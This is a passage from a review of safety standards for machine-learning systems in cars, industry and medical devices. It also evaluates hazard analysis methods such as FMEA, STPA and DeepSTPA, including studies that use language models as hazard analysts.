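- **Detector:** find at least 98 per cent of pedestrians after dark.
- **Data set:** include at least 20,000 pedestrians after dark.

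According to Abbaspour and colleagues, the links have to work in both directions. A team following them down would notice a requirement for night driving with no night pictures to support it. If the camera crews deliver pictures of only 5,000 pedestrians, the team could follow the links back up to see which safety requirement is at risk.

Abbaspour and colleagues list FMEA, STPA and HAZOP among the recommended methods for analysing the AI system, so a maker can use any of them. Makers also have to analyse the safety of the data set, monitor the system in use, and get new approval for any modified version before releasing it. The data provisions apply to supervised, semi-supervised and unsupervised learning. Reinforcement learning is not listed, although a reward function can have gaps just as a set of labels can.

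UL 4600 is a standard for evaluating autonomous products, and *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and other physical AI systems, cites its third edition. The standard relies on arguments backed by evidence. According to Schmitt and colleagues, makers have to argue that their testing follows best practice in machine learning, that they use "acceptable data" for training and testing, and that the learned function is acceptably robust to variation in the data. This gives the maker and the assessor a lot of room to decide what counts as "acceptable".

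### Hazards from components rated QM

Abbaspour and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm argue that car makers overlook some AI components because of how ISO 26262 rates them. The standard rates each hazardous event by severity (S), exposure (E, how likely the situation is) and controllability (C, how hard it is for the driver to prevent harm). A table converts these ratings into an automotive safety integrity level from A to D, with D the strictest, or into QM (quality management), which means the maker's ordinary quality processes are enough.

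The table is equivalent to adding the three numbers. A sum of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM.

In one example, a function lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. The car is on a similar road beside a motorway. Its perception software wrongly places it on the motorway and offers the function, and the driver accepts. The car then computes a wrong path, leaves its lane and hits another vehicle. The ratings are S2, E2 and C2, which add up to 6, so the result is QM.

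Under ISO 21448, the maker instead has to assess the remaining risk whenever severity and controllability are both above zero, however rare the situation is. Of the 36 combinations in the ISO 26262 table, 18 give QM, and in all 18 both ratings are above zero. A team that treats QM as "not safety-relevant" could therefore ignore hazards from half the table.

An STPA team would probably find another weakness in the example. The ISO 26262 analysis lists the event as not safety-relevant because the driver is responsible for using the function only on suitable roads. But the driver may not know which roads are suitable, and may take the software's mistaken offer of the function as a sign that this one is.

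Abbaspour and colleagues are right about the hazard, but they mostly correct a misreading of the standards, because a QM rating never exempted a component from ISO 21448. They also assume, for the sake of the example, that the remaining risk is too high. They report no failures of a real product, so the case shows that such hazards are possible but not how common they are.

Their example requirements show how hard the next step is. The software has to classify the road correctly at least 99 per cent of the time, with no more than one false classification in ten hours. It produces at least five confidence scores a second, or 180,000 in ten hours, and the first limit allows 1,800 of these to be wrong. If an unbroken error counts as one false classification, the software could be wrong for six minutes and still meet both limits. The requirement also needs a maximum error duration, like the misperception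 patterns for pedestrian detectors.

### Industrial systems

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, is a technical report for makers of safety-related systems in general. It notes that mature functional safety standards do not cover AI and that some forbid it. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the text unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

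The clause on process FMEA for offline training has two short paragraphs. They say that the purpose of process FMEA is to find and eliminate sources of bias and limitation in training, and they mention CFMEA, the version for classifiers, as an additional method. The clause doesn't list pipeline steps or failure modes, or provide rating scales. An annex also lists process FMEA among the criteria for deciding when engineers have tested a warehouse robot's neural network enough, but doesn't explain how to use an FMEA to decide this.

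TR 5469 is more helpful on connecting the data to the hazard analysis. It gives four criteria, applied here to the braking car:

| Criterion | Question for the braking car |
|---|---|
| Every safety-relevant scenario has data | Do the data sets include pedestrians crossing after dark? |
| The test data cover all reasonable variations | Do they include dark coats, umbrellas and unlit streets? |
| The data for each situation are large and diverse enough | Are there enough different people in dark coats? |
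| Results are stable under expected variations | Does the detector still find the same person in light rain? |

The first criterion would expose the missing night pictures because it starts from the hazards. The second depends on what the team considers a reasonable variation, so the team could easily leave out reflective strips.

In one of the report's examples, two people independently label the lane boundaries in each picture, and a third labels a random 10 per cent. This would catch many careless mistakes, but it would not catch the unlabelled people in front of dark hedges if all three labellers followed the same instructions.

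TR 5469 also classifies AI by its role. The pedestrian detector is at usage level A1, where AI makes automated decisions within a safety-related system. At level C, AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly. For instance, a route planner that sends the car through crowded streets can add to the risk because the brakes have to respond to pedestrians more often.

The report recommends considering procedures for post-release updates from the earliest stages of design. An annex on AI that existing standards can handle suggests a model change protocol, which defines in advance what the maker will do when an anomaly or a change in demand calls for a new version. The entry on night driving, with its thresholds of 8 and 10 per cent, could be part of such a protocol.

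A joint group of AI and functional safety experts is writing the planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440. Part 1 will contain requirements, Part 2 guidance and Part 3 examples. *Artificial intelligence*, the project page for Part 1 from the German standards body DIN, says Part 1 is for use alongside existing functional safety standards. The comment period on the committee draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* closed on 11 April 2026. All three parts were still in progress at the end of May, according to Belliardi's *IEC TC 65 Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (2026).

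The railway sector is moving more cautiously. CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2026), a draft amendment to the European standard for railway software, adds guidance on machine learning but leaves the core requirements unchanged.

### Medical devices

Makers of medical devices manage risk using the process in ISO 14971. ISO/TS 24971-2, published in June 2026, gives guidance on applying that process to devices with machine learning (ISO, 2026). A company whose model finds tumours in scans can use this guidance alongside ISO 14971 and the general guidance in ISO/TR 24971.

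The specification does not apply to devices that use large language models or generative AI. If the company added a language model to explain the results to patients, the whole device, including the tumour detector, would be out of scope on a literal reading. ISO 14971 would still apply, but without the new guidance. This is odd, because the added model would bring new risks without removing the old ones.

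### The documents compared

| Document | Status | Hazard analysis | Training data | Change after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Voluntary international standard, 2022 | Search for functional insufficiencies; analysis of offline training | Insufficiencies in measurement data | Monitoring in operation |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary specification, 2024 | FMEA, STPA, HAZOP and others | Data set life cycle with its own safety analysis | Monitoring; new approval for modified AI |
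| UL 4600 | Voluntary standard, third edition | Arguments and evidence; choice of technique left open | "Acceptable data" | Maker keeps the safety case up to date |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Technical report with no requirements, 2024 | Process FMEA, CFMEA, HAZOP guide words | Four criteria tied to the hazard analysis | Early planning; model change protocol |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | In progress in May 2026 | Not final | Not final | Not final |
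| ISO/TS 24971-2 | Voluntary guidance, June 2026 | ISO 14971 risk management process | No detail in ISO's abstract | Review of experience in use, under ISO 14971 |

### Questions the standards leave open

Schmitt and colleagues criticise the car standards and TR 5469 for not prescribing specific techniques for the whole training pipeline. Some freedom is reasonable, because a battery model and a pedestrian detector need different analyses. But with that freedom, two companies can both report a process FMEA of training even if only one has traced each defect to a hazard.

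The published documents also don't settle how much test data is enough. As with the drone's test flights, showing a miss rate below 1 per cent in one situation takes 299 pedestrians without a miss. If engineers consider four kinds of clothing, four kinds of weather, three levels of street lighting, and both adults and children, there are 96 combinations, which would take 28,704 pedestrians. TR 5469 mentions combinatorial testing, which can reduce the number by covering every pair of conditions instead of every full combination. Here 16 combinations would cover every pair and take 4,784 pedestrians, but the tests might then never include a child in a dark coat in the rain.

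ISO/PAS 8800 requires approval after retraining, but makers still have to decide how much of the old evidence they can reuse. TR 5469 notes that training data added to reduce one risk can disrupt the measures against others. Belliardi adds that makers often cannot patch a single component and may have to retrain the model. Repeating every test for each new version would be safest, but it would delay urgent corrections.

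The standards also do not specify how different two models must be before a maker can count them as independent. TR 5469 recommends diversity in the training data as well as in the software, and warns that comparing models trained on the same data is likely to leave gaps in the test data undetected. Its car example lists how to ensure enough diversity as a question, but gives no measure that a team could use instead of multiplying the two models' miss rates.

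AI agents have the least guidance. The car documents do not cover an airline's customer service agent, and the medical specification excludes language models even in medical devices. Belliardi reports that an IEC group is preparing a series on industrial agents, beginning with the fundamentals. He writes that the work needs to consider functional safety from the start.

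## Evidence on whether the adapted methods find more hazards

Standards such as ISO/PAS 8800 let manufacturers choose among FMEA, STPA and HAZOP, so they need to know which method finds the most hazards for the time it takes.

A good test would give one learned system to several independent teams, some using an adapted method and others the original. Each method needs several teams because even teams using the same method will write different lists. Every team would get the same number of hours. The organisers would then compare the lists with failures that appeared later, in tests or on the road. For instance, they would use Kidd and Spivey's night trials to credit any team that had listed reflective strips beforehand. They would also count the entries that matched no failure, since a long enough list will include almost any failure.

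A method can look better than it is if the team using it spends more hours on the analysis. Suppose one team spends 40 hours on ordinary STPA and finds 20 hazards, while another spends 120 hours on an adapted version and finds 30. The first team might also have found 30 if it had worked for 120 hours.

The drone study checked a proposed cause by retraining the drone with more wind, but this check did not test whether the method finds more hazards than ordinary STPA would.

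### A survey of 31 papers

*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, the 2023 paper that introduced DeepSTPA, begins with a survey. The researchers searched titles and abstracts for STPA, or the accident model behind it, together with terms for machine learning, learning-enabled systems or autonomous robots. They selected 144 papers, then dropped those that mentioned STPA only in passing, which left 59. Removing duplicates and papers that did not really combine STPA with learning left 31.

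Of these, 17 altered the method and the other 14 used STPA as it was. Most of the 17 combined STPA with another technique, such as fault trees, which trace an accident back to combinations of failures, or model checking, in which a program searches a formal model for rule violations. A few extended STPA to privacy or security. One of the 17 counted as modifications is XSTAMPP, a software tool for carrying out STPA.

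Only two of the 31 papers modelled a system's development as well as its operation, and both were about autonomous vehicles. The control diagrams in the other 29 would leave out development decisions, such as requesting images without setting a minimum number taken at night.

The survey doesn't collect the data needed to answer its question about how effective STPA is for learning systems. It sorts the papers by property protected, system studied, changes to the method, outputs and process modelled. None of these categories records how many hazards an analysis found or missed. Four of the 31 papers list test cases among their outputs, which would at least let someone check the analysis against the system's behaviour.

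### DeepSTPA against ordinary STPA

The same paper then compares DeepSTPA, which adds control loops for development and for the layers of a network, with ordinary STPA:

| Attribute | STPA | DeepSTPA |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards identified | Partially | Comprehensively |
| Causes identified | Partially | Comprehensively |
| Types of cause | Hardware, software | Hardware, software, machine learning model |
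| Phase covered | Operation | Development and operation |
| Time and cost | Low | High |
| Complexity | Low | High |

The researchers who developed DeepSTPA chose these ratings themselves, and they report neither the number of hazards nor the hours behind them.

The two columns also describe different systems. For STPA, the researchers used another team's analysis of a generic emergency braking system. For DeepSTPA, they analysed a braking controller trained by reinforcement learning. The generic system has no reward function, so no method could have found a gap in one. The researchers state that ordinary STPA cannot identify such errors because it does not model development, but Jatho and colleagues put developers into an STPA diagram without a new method. The comparison supports a narrower claim, that analysts who include the developers in the diagram can find the developers' mistakes.

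The braking analysis comes from *Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods* (Sun and Li, 2021). FRAM, the functional resonance analysis method, examines how ordinary variations in several activities can combine to cause an accident. Sun and Li applied all four methods to emergency braking, discussed combining them, and evaluated them with a framework from research on why people adopt new technology. Such a framework can help a company predict which method its engineers will accept, but they may accept a method that misses hazards.

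This baseline was easy to beat. One of its entries for the brake command amounts to "no brake command causes a hazard", without the context that Leveson and Thomas's handbook requires. *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), which used the same baseline, points out that it omits causal scenarios and safety requirements. The rating of "partially" for causes therefore reflects where the baseline analysis stopped, and is weak evidence of what STPA can find.

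DeepSTPA's case study also can't separate what the method contributed from what the analysts already knew. The analysis traces an error in the learned controller's estimate of the best action to four possible causes, including poor performance on new data and a need for too many training examples. Both are standard problems in reinforcement learning, and a specialist could have listed them without drawing a diagram. The researchers accept that a fuller list would need such a specialist.

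### How far two analyses agree

Sulaman and colleagues did keep the system the same. They compared FMEA and STPA on one collision-avoidance system:

| Found by | Hazards |
|---|---|
| Both methods | 13 |
| FMEA only | 8 |
| STPA only | 9 |
| Total | 30 |

The paper's conclusion that the two methods give similar results is true of the totals, 21 and 22 hazards, but more than half of the hazards appear in only one analysis. A company that used either method alone would have missed at least eight.

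The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many hazards both analyses missed. FMEA found 13 of the 22 STPA hazards, or 59 per cent. If it found the same share of all the hazards in the system, there are about 36, and about six are on neither list. This assumes that the two analyses are independent. Because some hazards are harder to find than others with either method, the true number missed is probably higher.

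The two lists share 43 per cent of their combined hazards, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference between them comes from the methods. If the lists from two teams that both used STPA also shared only 43 per cent, choosing a different method would matter no more than choosing a different team.

There are good reasons to expect such differences between teams. Younus, Kabir and colleagues (2025), in *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering*, observe that FMEA teams often identify failure modes by brainstorming, which makes the results subjective. They add that the work becomes speculative for new technology with no history of failures, which describes many learned components. Qi and colleagues similarly object that STPA's results depend on the knowledge and judgement of individual experts. These observations explain why analysts might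 disagree, but they do not measure how often analysts do.

Agreement between analyses is hard to measure because two people can describe the same hazard in different words. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* automatically compares STPA results from different language models. An early version compared identifiers, and reported total disagreement when two models only used different names for the same controller. Comparing the words in each entry solved that problem, but the match rate was still 43 to 61 percentage points lower than when entries were compared by meaning. Researchers who publish an agreement rate therefore need to explain how they matched the entries.

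### What an analysis costs

In *The Evolution of SRE at Google*, written for USENIX, an association for computing professionals, Falzone and Treynor Sloss (2024) describe how Google uses STPA to keep its online services running. They say that STPA requires "engineer-weeks of work per analysis" and that the analyses found hundreds of scenarios before they led to an outage.

Their main example is a program that reduces a service's quota, its allowance of computing resources, when the service appears to use less than it has. Cutting the quota below what the service needs is an unsafe control action. In 2021 the program received incorrect figures for a critical service and calculated a quota that was far too small. It delayed the change for several weeks so that someone could intervene, but nobody received a notice. The cut then took effect and caused a significant outage. Falzone and Treynor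 Sloss explain that engineers had paid close attention to how quotas were calculated but much less to the feedback the calculation relied on.

STPA explains this outage well, but an outage is easier to explain after it has happened. The hundreds of other scenarios are more impressive, though some might never have occurred. A comparison with similar services Google had reviewed in its usual way would show how much STPA added. The example also concerns a wrong measurement and a missing notice, so it is not evidence about learned behaviour.

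Training adds to the cost. According to *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google*, Google began with a class for 40 employees in 2021 and later developed its own course. Smaller studies are harder to compare. Sulaman et al. (2014), in *Hazard Analysis Using STPA*, conclude that STPA takes "moderate" effort, while the DeepSTPA paper calls the cost of ordinary STPA "low", and neither rating is specific enough for planning a budget.

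### Language models as hazard analysts

A language model can write hundreds of entries in minutes, which makes it attractive for such slow work. Qi and colleagues tried ChatGPT on the braking system and on a system that adjusts electricity demand, and compared the results with published human analyses. They used it in three ways:

- With a single request for a complete STPA, ChatGPT found some new unsafe control actions but missed some that the human analysts had found.
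- With a separate request for each step, it found all of the human analysts' entries and added others.
- When experts reviewed each answer before writing the next request, the result was the most complete, but it also took the most time and skill.

The last result is partly due to the experts. To measure ChatGPT's contribution, the researchers would also need a group of experts who spent the same time improving the published analysis without ChatGPT.

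The wording of the prompt also matters. Qi and colleagues asked ChatGPT about 38 control actions in the electricity system, using three kinds of prompt. One told ChatGPT to act as a safety expert, and another, the STPA prompt, spelled out the parts of an unsafe control action. With the STPA prompt, ChatGPT gave 1.5 fewer correct entries per control action than with the expert prompt, but the share of entries that were correct was 6 percentage points higher. A team might prefer the expert prompt if it wants ideas and the STPA prompt if it has little time for checking.

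Later trials measured the same trade-off between completeness and accuracy. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, had a model decide which hazards lead to which losses, and checked its answers against examples in the STPA handbook. For a nuclear power plant, recall was 100 per cent and precision 78.6 per cent, which means that, of 16 possible pairs, the model linked 11 correctly and three wrongly, and missed none. The result is less impressive than it looks, because linking every hazard to every loss would also give 100 per cent recall, with 69 per cent precision.

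The reference answers are another weakness. The handbook dates from 2018, so the model may have seen the examples in training. The researchers also report that the model found valid links that the handbook's experts had missed. If so, some of the answers counted as errors were correct.

*Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* (2026) tests how well models extract unsafe control actions when asked repeatedly. Recall levelled off at about 92 per cent, while precision fell with each extra request. If omissions were random and independent, a model that missed 30 per cent of the entries on each attempt would miss less than 1 per cent after four attempts. The plateau therefore suggests that the models kept missing the same entries, unless the reference list was wrong.

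As with Crombie and Byrne's loss scenarios, the number of entries is little evidence of quality. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, five models analysed a braking system, an infusion pump and a drone's automatic landing. GPT-4o listed an average of 45 unsafe control actions per system, and Claude Sonnet 4 listed 183. The software creates four slots for every control action, so a more detailed diagram automatically gives a longer list. No human experts scored the analyses, and the paper identifies expert scoring as the most important remaining check.

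*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, a proposal from Carnegie Mellon University, shows how quickly lists of hazards can grow. The researchers used GPT-4o to analyse an app that recommends walking trails. The analysis produced 145 losses for 20 groups of people and 1,159 hazards, and it cost less than two dollars. With human supervision, the model merged the hazards into 50 distinct ones. Reviewing the original 1,159 at one minute each would take a person about 19 hours, so the model would account for only a small part of the total cost.

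Some of the 50 are useful, such as recommending trails during hazardous conditions. Others, such as the lack of a central dashboard, are missing features, not hazards in STPA's sense. The handbook advises keeping to about ten hazards, partly to prevent this. Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, used a better measure in an early trial on a water heater. Two experienced analysts judged each response as useful and correct, incorrect, or not useful.

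### When the analyst shares the system's blind spots

Language models are trained on published text, so they are best at identifying hazards that people have already written about. Qi and colleagues divide risks by whether the analysts know them and whether the model can identify them. Analysts can use a model to find well-documented risks that they have overlooked. Risks from new technology, including machine learning, may be missing from the training data, and Qi and colleagues expect human specialists to do better on these. A model is therefore likely to help more with the brake pump than with an unfamiliar failure of the detector.

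The problem is worse when the analyst and the analysed system are built on the same model. Suppose a customer asks an airline's agent on a Wednesday to move her flight to "next Friday", meaning Friday of the following week. The agent books her for two days later. The airline then uses the same model to analyse the agent. The model lists "books the wrong date" as an unsafe control action and writes a test with the words "next Friday", but marks the earlier date as the correct answer. The agent passes the test, and the analysis looks complete.

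A second model from another developer may help, but the two will have learned from much of the same text. A person who handles bookings is a better check on this example because she knows what customers usually mean.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* offers some evidence on self-analysis. Its researchers used STPA to derive eight rules for tools like their own, such as keeping a log of every request. They then had language models analyse the tool and searched the results for the themes of those rules. Two stronger models covered all eight, and two weaker ones covered three. The researchers conclude that the model's ability is the limiting factor.

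Their other results make that doubtful. The weaker pair covered six themes when the researchers removed all the special instructions, and all eight when they gave it a longer description of the same tool. The search looks for keywords, so a longer text has more chances to match. In an earlier experiment, coverage rose sharply with the full set of instructions, but the increase disappeared when the researchers repeated the experiment under controlled settings.

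In a separate test, specific instructions did improve the models' responses. The researchers wrote 20 requests designed to provoke mistakes, such as inventing a safety standard or skipping a type of unsafe control action. Adding 21 rules about how to do STPA raised the average score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2, while general advice to be helpful, harmless and honest made almost no difference. Such rules can stop a model from citing a nonexistent standard, but they can't supply a hazard that neither the model nor whoever wrote the rules has thought of.

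### Structured analysis against brainstorming

Supporters of these methods can reply that a method is worth using if it finds more hazards than unstructured brainstorming, even if it misses some. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* takes this position, arguing that developers often apply existing approaches to AI harms ad hoc and concentrate on the model. Its researchers say their analysis led them to many hazards they would not otherwise have anticipated.

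This is a reasonable argument for doing some structured analysis. A team that works through the four types of unsafe control action has to consider late braking even if nobody would have mentioned it. But the argument is weaker for a labour-intensive adaptation, which has to improve on ordinary STPA as well as on brainstorming. FMEA also differs less from brainstorming, since teams often brainstorm to fill in the failure-mode column. Younus and colleagues add that companies often treat FMEA as a compliance exercise, and a team that only wants a completed form may think less carefully than one brainstorming without a form.

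The comparisons described here don't test the reply. Sulaman and colleagues and Sun and Li compared structured methods with each other, the DeepSTPA researchers compared two forms of STPA, and Qi and colleagues compared ChatGPT's results with human STPA. The Carnegie Mellon researchers relied on their own estimate of what they would have missed, which is hard to make after seeing the results.

A test could be small. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) recommends that AI companies without a structured method run a pilot to learn the costs and benefits of STPA. One or two people would study the method, which takes a few weeks for someone who already works in system safety, and then analyse one way a model could cause harm. The company could also ask a second group of the same size and similar experience to brainstorm about the same harm for the same number of hours,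 and keep both lists of hazards sealed until it had tested the model. Ten companies doing this would produce a useful comparison, though the lists from one company would prove little.
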